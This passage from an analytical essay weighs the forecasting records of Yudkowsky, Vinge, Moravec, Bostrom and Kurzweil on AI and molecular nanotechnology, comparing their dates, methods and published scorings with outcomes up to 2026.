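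In full, the 2001 estimate for the institute's AI includes the caveat that, as always with basic research, the date is "only a guess" and depends heavily on funding. A defender of the estimate thought it read more like a 70% confidence range than a 90% one. If so, we can learn little from the miss, because a well-calibrated forecaster misses three such ranges in ten.

The hedge sounds less sincere next to Yudkowsky's message of January 2001, in which he told his reader that 2025 was so far beyond the expected Singularity that "you can go ahead and rely on it". He was unsure whether it would come in 2008 or 2015, but almost certain, again wrongly, that it would come before 2025.

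### The missing successes

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, made the most substantial reply in the comments under the post. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident but thought Garfinkel had drawn the wrong lesson. He argued that Yudkowsky is one of the best few thinkers in the world on a very hard subject, and that other people seem to have cleaner records mainly because they never made any big claims. For anyone who breaks new ground, he said, "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Over the previous decade, effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their money and careers, had moved a long way towards Yudkowsky's views on AI, and Ngo thought this was much stronger evidence than any of the misses.

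That last point is weaker than it looks. As Garfinkel notes, Yudkowsky and Bostrom did more than anyone else to develop and spread these concerns, so many people now agree with Yudkowsky because he persuaded them. Their agreement is some evidence that his arguments are right, since it shows that they are persuasive, but these people did not reach their views independently. Agreement from experts who came to similar worries by other routes is better evidence.

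Ngo proposed correcting Yudkowsky's numbers for overconfidence but still giving his overall view of the subject a lot of weight. For example, if Yudkowsky gives the claims behind his research a 90% probability and everyone else gives them 10%, a funder could lower his figure to 45% and give it a 30% weight. The combined estimate would be about 20%, compared with 10% if the funder ignored him. Ngo argued that a factor of two seldom changes whether a grant in such an uncertain field is worth making, so finding the people with the right ideas matters more than finding those with the best-calibrated numbers.

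Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, answered that the numbers matter a great deal to anyone making decisions now. His example was work to prevent pandemics that could wipe out humanity. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, that work makes a lasting difference in only 1 in 10,000 possible futures. If the risk from AI is below 50%, the work makes a lasting difference in more than half of them.

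Ngo and Shah reach different answers partly because Ngo looks at the chance of disaster and Shah at the chance of escaping it. Halving a 90% chance of disaster halves the value of preventing it, which is the modest effect Ngo had in mind, but it also raises the chance of escape from 10% to 55%. Halving a 99.99% chance of disaster raises the chance of escape from 0.01% to about 50%, or about 5,000 times higher. Someone choosing what to read or study can largely ignore Yudkowsky's overconfidence, but his record of ranges that were too narrow is directly relevant to a funder who has to divide money between AI and pandemics.

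In reflections added after the discussion, Garfinkel wrote that the first change he would make in a second version is either to drop the overall claim about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky or to defend it more explicitly. In the post, he acknowledges that Yudkowsky has probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone and developed many of the arguments. He then sets out the misses but doesn't work out how far they offset those advantages. The evidence supports giving Yudkowsky's estimates less weight than they would deserve without the misses. Concluding that they deserve no more weight than anyone else's takes a further judgement, which readers may make differently.

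Long study of a technology is weaker evidence that someone can predict its arrival than it might seem, though. By 1999 Yudkowsky had been thinking about nanotechnology for eight years and still didn't have a good sense of when it would come. Garfinkel continued to defend including the nanotechnology case.

### Discounting a person and discounting an argument

Deferring to someone means moving your estimate towards theirs because they hold it, without checking their reasons. Their record of missed forecasts is directly relevant to how far you should move. It matters much less if you do check their reasons, though it is still a warning to look hard for gaps they may not have noticed.

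A failed forecast can also count against an argument, whoever makes it, if the argument depends on the same premise. Here the failed premise was that people were about to build assemblers. The case for worrying about AI depends instead on the claims that AI will become more capable than people and that its makers will be unable to control what it aims for. People can test those claims by studying AI systems, but the history of Zyvex will be little help.

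In 1999 Yudkowsky expected AI to save humanity from nanotechnology. Nanotechnology is still part of his account of AI risk, but now as a weapon that AI might build. He already thought along these lines in the 2008 debate, when Hanson asked whether he expected the economy to grow by twenty orders of magnitude in a week. He replied that this didn't sound right except at the tail end, after the AI had nanotechnology. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a sceptical review of the idea, describes a more recent version, in which an AI builds diamond-like "bacteria" that copy themselves using sunlight and kill everyone. Yudkowsky presents this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do.

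*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to the book on AI risk by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, cites algae as evidence that such machines are possible. An alga is a solar-powered factory about a thousandth of a millimetre wide that can copy itself in less than a day, and its ribosomes will build any protein they have instructions for. This is a good argument that self-copying machines made of protein are possible, but it doesn't show that anyone could design a new kind quickly or make one out of diamond.

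The history of the assembler does count against this step in the argument. If researchers mainly lacked good designs, a much more intelligent designer might supply them quickly. If the main obstacles were contamination, unreliable tips and reactions that nobody can predict without trying them, an AI would have to do experiments too, and those take time. The history of the microscope tip suggests that these experimental obstacles caused at least some of the delay. This objection would be just as strong if Yudkowsky's forecasting record were perfect. But it weakens the case for only one route to catastrophe, since an AI that could do serious harm by other means wouldn't need nanotechnology.

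In another online discussion, a commentator drew a milder lesson from the same history, without judging Yudkowsky. The commentator recalled the 2010 date and the alarm about grey goo, and thought that AI might disappoint its forecasters in the same way, but that this was less likely than it had been for nanotechnology. That seems right, because AI systems have been useful and profitable long before reaching the final goal, while there was never a crude assembler that anyone wanted to buy. The step from today's systems to one that surpasses people at everything could still stall, and the most confident forecasts of disaster depend on that step.

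Garfinkel's argument is therefore most useful to people who adopted Yudkowsky's near-certainty on his authority. They have good reason to treat his view as one informed opinion among several and to move towards the others. People who reached their own estimate by working through the arguments, including Yudkowsky's, would need to find a fault in those arguments before lowering it.

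## AI dates from Vinge, Moravec and Bostrom in the 1990s

Garfinkel judged Yudkowsky's views on AI partly by a forecast about nanotechnology. Forecasts about AI itself are a more direct test. In the 1990s, three people in or near the same circle predicted dates for AI that we can check: Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist; Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University; and Nick Bostrom.

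All three extrapolated the growth of computing power, but not independently. Vinge cited Moravec for the trend, and Bostrom used Moravec's figure for the power of the brain. Bostrom also publicised Moravec's latest paper in *ANNOUNCEMENT* (1998), a message to the Extropians' mailing list.

### Vinge's window

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, told a NASA symposium that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He thought it might come from AI, computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biological improvements to the brain. Charles Platt, who surveyed nanotechnology laboratories for Wired the same year, had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years. Vinge therefore gave specific years, writing that he would be surprised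 if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge's thirty years ran out in 2023. The window is still open, but most of it has passed. AI had solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics by the end of 2026, but Vinge expected much more, and it hasn't happened. He thought superhuman machines would design still better ones, and that within a month or two people would no longer be in charge.

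When most of a forecast window has passed without the predicted event, that counts somewhat against the forecaster. Vinge gave no odds, but "surprised" might mean a 5% chance of a date before 2005 and a 5% chance of one after 2030. If the other 90% was spread evenly over the years between, the chance of superhuman intelligence by the end of 2026 was 81%. Anyone who held that view in 1993 should by now have raised the chance of a date after 2030 from 5% to 27%.

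In notes from 2003, printed in *Technological Singularity* (2013), Vinge still thought the range reasonable. But he now considered the strongest argument against his forecast to be that people might build computers as powerful as a brain and not know how to program them. Half-jokingly, he proposed a law that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. If that were true, each thousandfold increase in computing power would bring the same improvement.

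### Moravec's estimate of the brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, predicted that home computers would match the brain's computing power before 2030. He measured that power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, and worked it out from the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which biologists understand unusually well:

1. The retina looks for edges and movement at about a million points in the image, about ten times a second. That makes 10 million detections a second.
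2. A robot's vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would need 1,000 MIPS to match the retina.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching all of it would take 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second.

The third step is the weakest, because it assumes that programmers could imitate the rest of the brain as efficiently as they imitate the retina. Moravec's estimate had also risen a hundredfold. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), he recalls estimating the brain's computing power at 1 trillion operations a second in 1974 and 10 trillion in the 1980s. The last tenfold increase, to 100 trillion, came from scaling up the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons.

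Errors of this size shift the date by only a few years, because computing power grows exponentially. A tenfold error shifts it by 3.3 years if computing power doubles every year, and by five years if it doubles every 18 months. The doubling time matters more. Moravec put the computers used for AI in 1998 at 500 MIPS, which would have to double 17.6 times to reach his target. They would reach it in about 2016 if they doubled every year, as he thought computers were then doing, in 2024 if they doubled every 18 months, and in 2033 if they doubled every two years. His forecast of "before 2030" therefore left room for the slowdown that followed.

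The forecast has come true for arithmetic. In January 2025 Nvidia launched the RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers that performs about 105 trillion operations a second. Its launch price was $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1998 money, not including the rest of the computer. The main processor in a fast desktop runs at only a few hundred thousand MIPS, hundreds of times too slow to meet the forecast. But the card is the fairer comparison because, like the retina, it can do one simple calculation on a great many image points at once.

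Moravec was much too optimistic about memory. He estimated that the brain holds about 100 million megabytes, and expected computer memory to grow in step with speed because computers had always had about one byte for each instruction per second. The Nvidia card has about 32,000 megabytes, roughly 1/3,000 of his estimate for the brain. He also expected chips to start using a new kind of quantum component within about a decade. They didn't, but engineers kept improving ordinary transistors, so this made no difference to the date.

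An earlier hardware forecast by Moravec did even better. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10 trillion operations a second before 2010. He reports that Virginia Tech passed that mark by 2004 with 1,100 Macintosh computers costing about $6 million.

He wrote in 1998 that humanlike robots would probably arrive without help from molecular computers. His date for AI therefore didn't depend on nanotechnology, so the failure to build an assembler is no reason to doubt it. Yudkowsky's date did partly depend on nanotechnology.

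### From computing power to skill

To turn a date for hardware into a date for intelligence, Moravec also had to claim that machines gain skills about as fast as researchers get faster computers. He offered chess as evidence. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary chess program used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to a computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain was only about a thirtieth as efficient at chess as it could be, which would explain why the two were evenly matched.

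But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and Moravec could have fitted almost any other result by choosing a different fraction. In 2009 a program on a mobile phone, Pocket Fritz 4, won a tournament in Buenos Aires at grandmaster strength while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second. Better programming had cut the number of positions needed about ten-thousandfold. The computing power a skill requires depends heavily on how well the program is written, so we can't predict when machines will acquire that skill from a single estimate of the brain's computing power.

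Moravec's predictions about robots are a better test because they included dates. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), he described four generations of "universal robots".

| Dates | Computing power | New ability | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | 1,000 MIPS | Moves around a house and handles everyday objects | Missed, though computers were fast enough by 1999 |
| 2010–2020 | 30,000 MIPS | Learns from its own successes and mistakes | Missed as a general-purpose product |
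| 2020–2030 | 1 million MIPS | Practises tasks in simulation and imitates people | Still open; engineers train robots in simulation, but for a limited range of tasks |
| 2030–2040 | 3 million MIPS | Reasons as well as a person | Still open; AI without a body already reasons well |

The first generation of robots was supposed to climb stairs, weed lawns, tune up cars and cook particular gourmet meals. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) raised his forecast of the fourth generation's computing power tenfold but did not change its dates. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), he expected robots the size of people to be vacuuming, dusting, delivering packages and taking out the rubbish by 2010, and robots with human intelligence by 2040. Nobody sold such a household robot in 2010, and humanoid robots are still rare in homes.

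He did correctly describe a more modest product, a cheap vacuum cleaner that would fit under furniture, learn its way around the house, and return to a dock to recharge and empty itself. iRobot began selling a simpler version, the Roomba, in 2002 and added the self-emptying dock in 2018.

Moravec had already seen that reliability was the main obstacle. Customers sent robots back if they worked perfectly for a month and then fell down the stairs or rolled over someone's foot, and he thought six months without trouble was the minimum. His colleagues' experimental car crossed the United States in 1995, driving itself more than 95% of the time, but Waymo didn't open a driverless taxi service to the general public until 2020. Covering the last 5% took 25 years, during which computers became tens of thousands of times more powerful per dollar.

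Moravec also said that his claim that computing power was enough would be proved wrong if robots still lacked some human or animal skills after their computers matched the whole brain. A home computer can now match his figure for the brain's speed, but no robot has the all-round manual skill of a person. This shows that the right software doesn't follow automatically from the hardware, though it doesn't show that brains have something computers can't have.

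Moravec was more accurate about the order in which computers would gain skills. He compared human abilities to a landscape that computers were slowly flooding. Arithmetic was already under water, chess and theorem proving were in the foothills, and hand-eye coordination and social interaction were on the peaks. AI reached the top level in mathematics before it could tidy a kitchen, although it learned to hold a conversation sooner than he expected. He also predicted that large computers at the factory would learn skills and that makers would copy the results into many cheaper machines, which is roughly how companies now train and distribute AI.

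However, Moravec thought nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to imitate a person when there were already so many people, so AI would have to wait for cheap machines. Companies now spend billions of dollars on computers for AI, which they can afford because one trained system can serve millions of customers at once. Moravec had described this advantage but had not applied it to the cost of the first copy.

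### Bostrom's case for 2033

Bostrom set out the case for superintelligence in the first third of this century, or by about 2033, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He defined superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes the most gifted people at almost everything, including scientific discovery, good judgement and social skills.

Bostrom took Moravec's figure of 100 trillion operations a second as his lower estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain. He calculated the upper estimate by multiplying the brain's 100 billion neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, which gave about 10¹⁷ operations a second, a thousand times more. The fastest supercomputer of 1997 ran at 1.5 trillion. He forecast that if computing power doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and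 the higher one between 2015 and 2024. Both forecasts were right. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed the lower figure in 2005, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Summit passed the higher one in 2018.

Bostrom was less successful with software. He correctly expected machines to learn from a flood of data instead of from facts typed in by hand. But he proposed to copy the way the brain learns, and made "a wild guess" that neuroscientists would understand its basic principles well enough by 2012, which they still don't. He thought little of backpropagation, which trains an artificial neural network by working out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusting it accordingly. He wrote that it worked for a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well". In 2012, a network of about 650,000 artificial neurons trained by backpropagation won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin,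 and backpropagation is now the standard method in deep learning.

Bostrom's date for superintelligence, 2033, hasn't passed, and no existing system meets his definition. His forecast will be hard to score even then, because in a 2008 postscript he explained that he had deliberately written "the case for", that one could also make a case against, and that he gave superintelligence by 2033 less than a 50% chance. He wrote this 25 years before the deadline, so it wasn't an excuse for a miss, but readers of the original abstract could easily have thought he was more confident.

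Bostrom also wrote in a 2005 postscript that molecular nanotechnology, which might one day make it possible to copy a brain into a computer, was "receiving increasing funding and attention". Nearly all the new money was going to nanotechnology in the broad sense, so he seems to have made the same mistake as Yudkowsky, who had moved his own date earlier because of large investments. Bostrom's main argument didn't rely on nanotechnology.

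Bostrom also had an answer to people who expected AI to disappoint again because it had disappointed before. He borrowed it from Moravec, who had noticed that AI researchers worked with about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990 because their computer budgets shrank as fast as computers got cheaper. If slow computers had held AI back, its past failures were weak evidence of what would happen once researchers had fast ones. This was a good reply to an outside view because it gave a cause for the failures and implied that progress would speed up once that cause was gone. Progress did speed up, though the robots show that slow computers were not the only obstacle.

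Advocates of the assembler had no comparable measure of progress. The closest was a graph Yudkowsky remembered, which showed the smallest piece of matter people could manipulate. Faster computers kept making AI better, but moving smaller pieces of matter didn't bring researchers steadily closer to a machine that builds things. All three forecasters did well at predicting computing power, for which Moravec had almost a century of data, and worse at predicting what people would manage to do with it.

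According to Moravec, many long-standing AI researchers scoffed at the idea of fully intelligent machines within a few decades and thought a few centuries more believable. Neither date has arrived, but AI's progress by 2026 fits Moravec's forecast of 2040 much better than a timeline of centuries.

### Two studies of old AI forecasts

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 forecasts, made since 1950, of when AI would match human abilities. Armstrong worked at Bostrom's institute and Sotala at the one Yudkowsky had helped to found, so this early criticism of AI dates came from within the forecasters' own circle. Armstrong reduced each forecast to a single year, taking the midpoint of any range. Vinge's window, for example, became 2017, 24 years after he wrote.

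Forecasters most often predicted that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years. Of the 62 experts, 21 (34%) gave a date in that range, as did 13 of the 33 non-experts (39%), and the 15 forecasts that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Experts' dates often differed by fifty years. Only 12 of 55 forecasters gave a date within five years of the end of their own life expectancy, which does not support the popular theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying.

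Experts' predictions resembled those of non-experts, which suggests that the experts were also guessing but doesn't prove that their dates were equally bad. If people always predict AI in twenty years, they will be wrong for decades before they are eventually right, and we can't tell when that will be from how long they have been wrong. Armstrong and Sotala therefore recommended being much less certain about any AI date, rather than predicting a later one.

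They also objected to forecasts that go straight from computing power to AI, and cited Bostrom's paper as an example that compares computers with the brain. Such forecasts assume that AI takes only steady work, which is fairly predictable, but it may need new insights, whose timing is hard to predict. They compared it to guessing when someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture of 1859 about prime numbers. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, and the community behind the proof-checking language Lean certified it. Someone in 2012 would have found it very hard to predict that year. But the proof also weakens the distinction between work and insight, because the insight came partly from an AI that owed much of its ability to more computing power.

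In Open Philanthropy's study of past AI forecasts, Muehlhauser (2016) attributed 18 of 65 individual forecasts (28%) to the close-knit futurists of the 1990s, who met on mailing lists such as the Extropians' or regularly corresponded with people who did. He knew of only three individual forecasts published between 1971 and 1992. Two were Moravec's, and all three extrapolated computing power towards an estimate of the brain's.

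If the errors of any two members of the group have a correlation of 0.5, the average of all 18 dates is about as informative as the average of two independent ones. But the group's true share of AI forecasts may be smaller than 28%. Contractors working with Yudkowsky's institute made the original collection, and Muehlhauser suspects they gathered the forecasts that were easiest for them to find. People who knew the machine-learning community better might have compiled a rather different list.

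## Kurzweil's paired dates for nanotechnology and AI

Unlike Vinge, Moravec and Bostrom, who gave dates only for AI, Ray Kurzweil predicted dates for both AI and the assembler. He used the same method for both, so his record shows how well that method worked for each technology.

Kurzweil is an American inventor who built early machines for reading print aloud and recognising speech. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected "full MNT" around 2025 and "strong AI" a few years later, around 2029. MNT stands for molecular nanotechnology, by which he meant assemblers that turn information into physical products. He used "strong AI" to mean AI that exceeds human intelligence. The year 2025 passed without such an assembler, and 2029 is still to come.

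Kurzweil had ties to Drexler's circle. Minsky, who supervised Drexler's doctorate, was also Kurzweil's mentor, and Reason's *More More More* reports on Kurzweil's keynote speech at the Foresight Institute's 2000 conference.

### The dates

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 an AI would pass the Turing test by conversing in text so well that nobody could tell it from a person. He also expected that by 2009 researchers would have demonstrated machines built atom by atom, and that by 2019 companies would be starting to use them. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) keeps the date for AI but moves the one for nanotechnology.

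| Year said | Molecular manufacturing | AI at a human level |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Demonstrations by 2009, first commercial uses by 2019 | 2029 |
| 2005 | Around 2025 | Around 2029 |
| 2024 | "Maturing" during the 2030s | 2029 |

The AI date hasn't moved in 25 years, while the nanotechnology date has slipped by at least five years and become much vaguer. "Maturing" could describe a field that has assemblers or one still working towards them. The order has also changed. In 2005 Kurzweil expected nanotechnology to come first and to help produce AI by supplying faster computers and tiny robots that would scan the brain from inside. AI has since advanced a great deal without that help.

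### One method for two technologies

Kurzweil calls his method the law of accelerating returns. It works like this:

1. He takes a measure of some information technology, such as the amount of computation a dollar buys, and plots it on a scale on which steady doubling makes a straight line.
2. He extends the line. When one kind of hardware reaches its limits, he assumes that engineers will find another, as they did when they replaced vacuum tubes with transistors.
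3. He works out how much of the measured quantity a goal requires, and reads off the date.

For AI, Kurzweil extrapolated computation per dollar to the power of the brain, much as Moravec had. The trend continued, though more slowly than Kurzweil had said. In 2005 he wrote that computation per dollar was doubling every year, which would have multiplied it by about 262,000 in 18 years. In his 2024 book, he gives the actual increase as a factor of about 11,200, a doubling every sixteen months. Yearly doubling would have reached that level about four and a half years sooner, which matters little for a forecast made decades ahead.

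Kurzweil based his date for nanotechnology on the shrinking size of parts. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), he told a committee of the US House of Representatives that technology was shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension every decade, so most of it would be "nanotechnology" by the 2020s. He therefore put the "golden age of nanotechnology", when people would turn software directly into products, "a couple of decades away".

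The word "nanotechnology" changes meaning after the "therefore". The trend was about nanotechnology in the broad sense, while the golden age depended on assemblers, machines that place molecules one at a time. A chip factory can make 50-nanometre parts without being any closer to building an assembler.

Even if we treat the trend as a measure of progress towards the assembler, it doesn't lead to 2025. By 2005 Kurzweil had lowered the rate of shrinking from a factor of 5.6 per decade to about four. The best commercial chips then had features of about 90 nanometres, and an atom is about 0.2 nanometres wide. Chip features would therefore reach the size of an atom in about 2049 at the newer rate, or about 2040 at the older one.

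Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns didn't cover the assembler, by his own rule. He writes in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010) that the law applies only to information technologies, and gives men's razors, which have gone from one blade to four, as an example of something it leaves out. In 2005 he had argued that manufacturing would become an information technology once assemblers could build things from software. If so, the law might describe how fast molecular manufacturing would improve after the first assembler, but it can't be used to predict when the first assembler will arrive.

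The 2005 book lists demonstrations instead of measuring a trend. They include a motor made of 78 atoms, a carbon nanotube conveyor that carried indium particles, and a DNA robot that walked on legs ten nanometres long. These were real achievements, but they have no common unit, so nobody could plot them on one trend line. Kurzweil also conceded that nobody had fully specified a design for an assembler.

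A better measure would be the number of atoms that researchers have bonded into a chosen pattern by mechanical force. That number rose from one in 2003, in Osaka, to 18 in 2026, in Ottawa, doubling about every five and a half years. At that pace it would reach the four million atoms of Drexler and Merkle's robot arm in about 2124. Two points make a very poor trend, and a single good idea could break it. But applying Kurzweil's method to the assembler would have required a measure like this one, and the resulting date would not have been 2025.

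The method also leaves room to round towards earlier dates. In the 2000 speech that Reason reported, Kurzweil said that the rate of progress was doubling every decade, and that the next 20 to 25 years would bring a century of progress at the present rate. With that doubling time, it would take 30 years. In 2001 he made a forecast about a quantity that is measured, life expectancy. He wrote that it was growing by almost half a year every year, and would be growing by more than a year every year within a decade. By 2016 he had moved that date to 2029. Dan Luu, whose review of futurists found that most did poorly, puts the actual yearly gain at about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, with no sign of acceleration.

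In 2005 Kurzweil thought sceptics of nanotechnology and AI were making the same mistake. He summed up Smalley's case against the assembler as "We don't have X today, therefore X is impossible", and wrote that AI's critics argued the same way. His point is a fair reply to someone who says a technology can never exist, though Smalley also had chemical objections. It doesn't help predict when a technology will arrive, because a machine that nobody has built yet may be five years away or two hundred.

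### Scores from 6% to 94%

Unusually for a futurist, Kurzweil has published hundreds of dated predictions. People have graded them many times, and the scores differ so much that a reader could cite them to support almost any opinion of him.

Kurzweil's own estimate of his accuracy is the highest. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, a critical article by the science journalist John Rennie, quotes a note of January 2010 in which Kurzweil counted 108 predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book. He judged 89 of them entirely correct and another 13 "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years, for a total of 94%. By October he had recounted and found 147 predictions in the same book, of which he judged 115 correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong, or 86% on the same basis.

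An article that repeated the 86% figure referred readers to Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions. Luu graded an archived copy of that list and found 7% of the predictions accurate.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Disappointment in the Future*, listed Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 a year before they came due. One commenter scored 9 of 31 right on a generous reading and 2 of 31 on a strict one. Yudkowsky himself objected to how detailed the predictions were. He asked where Kurzweil was getting all the details, since each one is another way for a prediction to fail.

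Stuart Armstrong, who had studied old AI forecasts with Sotala, organised the largest assessment of Kurzweil's predictions. He divided the predictions for 2019 into 105 statements and sent them to volunteers, 34 of whom returned 3,078 verdicts. The 2019 predictions did much worse than those for 2009, which an earlier assessment had found roughly half right and half wrong.

| Grader | Predictions graded | Share right |
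|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil in January 2010, as quoted by IEEE Spectrum | 108 for 2009 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% |
| Commenter under *Disappointment in the Future*, generous reading | 31 for 2009 | 29% |
| The same commenter, strict reading | 31 for 2009 | 6% |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list | 7% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 12% true, 12% weakly true |

Part of the difference comes from the choice of predictions. Kurzweil counted everything in the book, including statements that were hard to get wrong. The prediction for 2019 that volunteers judged most accurate was that a human underclass would still be an issue. Another prediction for that year was that the brain has many specialised regions, which anatomists had known for centuries. Editors compiling a list for an encyclopedia will probably pick more striking claims, which fail more often. All five statements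 that the volunteers unanimously marked false were about virtual reality and remote presence, such as lifelike touch at a distance.

Kurzweil's score also depends on how a grader divides the text, because he often put several claims into one sentence. Suppose 70% of his claims were right, each independently of the others. He would score 70% if a grader marked each claim separately, but about 34% if the grader marked sentences of three claims and required all three to be right.

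Scoring the predictions also depends on how their wording is read. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and counted this as correct because people clipped music players to their sleeves. He also counted his prediction of displays that project images onto the eye as correct, because a few existed and he hadn't said they would be common. But he had said that three-dimensional chips would be "commonly used", and he counted that as correct too, although IEEE Spectrum describes them as a niche product in 2010. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, the assessment of the 2009 predictions, points out that a statement such as "X is Y" can mean that X is always Y, usually Y, or Y at least once.

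A loose reading can make one of Kurzweil's predictions correct, but if that reading was already true when he made the prediction, it removes most of the prediction's content. In February 2005 he told an audience that "by 2010 computers will disappear" into clothing and the surroundings. This was literally false. If he meant that phones and other small devices would do the work of computers, the prediction was true in 2010, but IEEE Spectrum notes that it was also true in 2005, when many of his listeners had such devices in their pockets.

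Strict graders can be unfair to Kurzweil. Another commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* points out that readers who misunderstand a prediction are in effect grading a random one, and most random predictions are false. Misunderstandings therefore lower the score more often than they raise it.

The patterns within these percentages are more useful than the percentages themselves, none of which is the chance that Kurzweil's next date will be right. A different commenter on Yudkowsky's list gave Kurzweil 6 out of 7 on purely technical predictions, and 5 out of 24 on those that also depended on what people would buy and do. His twenty-year predictions also did worse than his ten-year ones. Both patterns are reasons to doubt a long-range forecast about society, but they matter less for the 2029 date for AI, because we can now examine AI systems directly.

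### AI first, then the assembler

Kurzweil also connected the two technologies in the opposite direction, writing in 2005 that if strong AI came first, it could "solve any remaining design problems" and so produce full nanotechnology. He assumed that few problems would remain by then, because he expected nanotechnology to be nearly finished, or already here, when AI arrived.

The recent version requires the AI to do much more. In Soft Machines, Richard Jones wrote in 2025 that Silicon Valley's evangelists expect artificial general intelligence to arrive soon and to develop molecular nanotechnology rapidly. He doesn't name them, but Yudkowsky and Soares describe something similar in the material for their 2025 book, where a superintelligence builds self-copying molecular machines. An AI that tried this today would start from patterns of 18 carbon atoms and still have almost all of the development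 to do.

When an AI forecast includes a prediction about nanotechnology, the missed forecasts of molecular assemblers count directly against that part of it. This is true whether or not the forecasters resemble Drexler or AI belongs in the same reference class as nanotechnology, because the old and new nanotechnology predictions depend on the same chemistry.

Jones replies that it depends on why the assembler is late. If politics was the only obstacle, he thinks AI could plausibly deliver the technology quickly. If Drexler took the wrong lessons from biology and the design is at fault, it isn't clear that AI would help, because more intelligence can't get a machine to work if its design is unworkable.

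Jones's argument is a good one against expecting AI to build Drexler's factory. It is weaker against the wider forecast, because a capable AI could notice that the design was wrong and try another. In 2022 Ben Snodin, a researcher who had worked on the subject at Bostrom's institute, gave a rough estimate of 5–25% for the chance that a stiff, dry system like Drexler's could ever make cheap, high-performance products, and 20–70% for the chance that some kind of nanoscale machinery could match it. But softer machines might not be able to make the same products, so a forecaster who switches to them can't assume they would deliver everything Drexler promised.

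The best evidence that AI can help comes from work on proteins. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of natural proteins, and other AI systems now design new ones. These systems have already made the first stage of Drexler's protein route much easier.

The success may not carry over to the later stages. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had worked out over half a century, while the Ottawa team's attempts to place carbon amount to 351 transfers, all with the same kind of molecule. An AI could also learn from calculated reactions, if experiments showed that the calculations were reliable. Designers also need to know more than a protein's shape to make it hold a reactive molecule in place and release it at the right moment. Snodin thought the protein route more promising than the microscope, but when he wrote, nobody had shown that designed proteins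 could position molecules for assembly.

Snodin also guessed that there was a 1–2% chance of molecular manufacturing arriving by 2040 if transformative AI did not come first. He thought researchers had come perhaps 10% of the way in 35 years, a pace at which the rest would take another 315. His median date, assuming the technology is possible, was 2110, which allows for much faster progress later, including help from AI. He called the numbers "very made up", and they deserve little weight as measurements. But they show that by 2022 someone who took molecular manufacturing seriously, and had worked at the institute most closely tied to the old circle, expected it far later than Drexler or Kurzweil had.

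For the case in which transformative AI does come first, Snodin multiplied three guesses:

- a 16% chance that transformative AI arrives by 2040
- a 50% chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible
- a 40% chance that, if both are true, the nanotechnology follows by 2040

The product is about 3%. The first figure, the chance of transformative AI, looks low after the progress of the past four years. Raising it to 80% and keeping the other two figures gives 16%. An earlier arrival would leave the AI more time, which is a reason to raise the 40%, but the history of unreliable microscope tips and contaminated surfaces is a reason to lower it. Halving it to 20% would cut the chance of getting both technologies by 2040 from 16% to 8%, while the chance of transformative AI would stay at 80%.

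Kurzweil's 2045 date for the Singularity is a joint forecast of this sort. In the 2024 book, he defines the Singularity as the point when people multiply their intelligence millions of times by merging with AI, and he expects nanotechnology to connect the brain to it. That would take an assembler, or something that can do the same work inside a living brain. The failure to build assemblers therefore counts heavily against the 2045 date but very little against his 2029 date for AI, which can come true without them.

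## AI forecasts checked against the results of deep learning

Kurzweil's 2029 date for AI is three years away, so it can't be checked yet. Since 2022, many people have made shorter-term forecasts about AI, often with probabilities and on questions that a test score or a company's revenue could settle. Most of these forecasts predicted progress later than it happened, unlike the assembler forecasts that have come due, which were too early.

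### Forecasts that have come due

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament in 2022 with 169 participants. About half were experts on AI or other global risks. The rest were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events. Participants first forecast alone, then argued in teams and revised their numbers. Three questions were about how well AI would do by June 2025 on standard tests of competition mathematics, academic knowledge and understanding of long texts.

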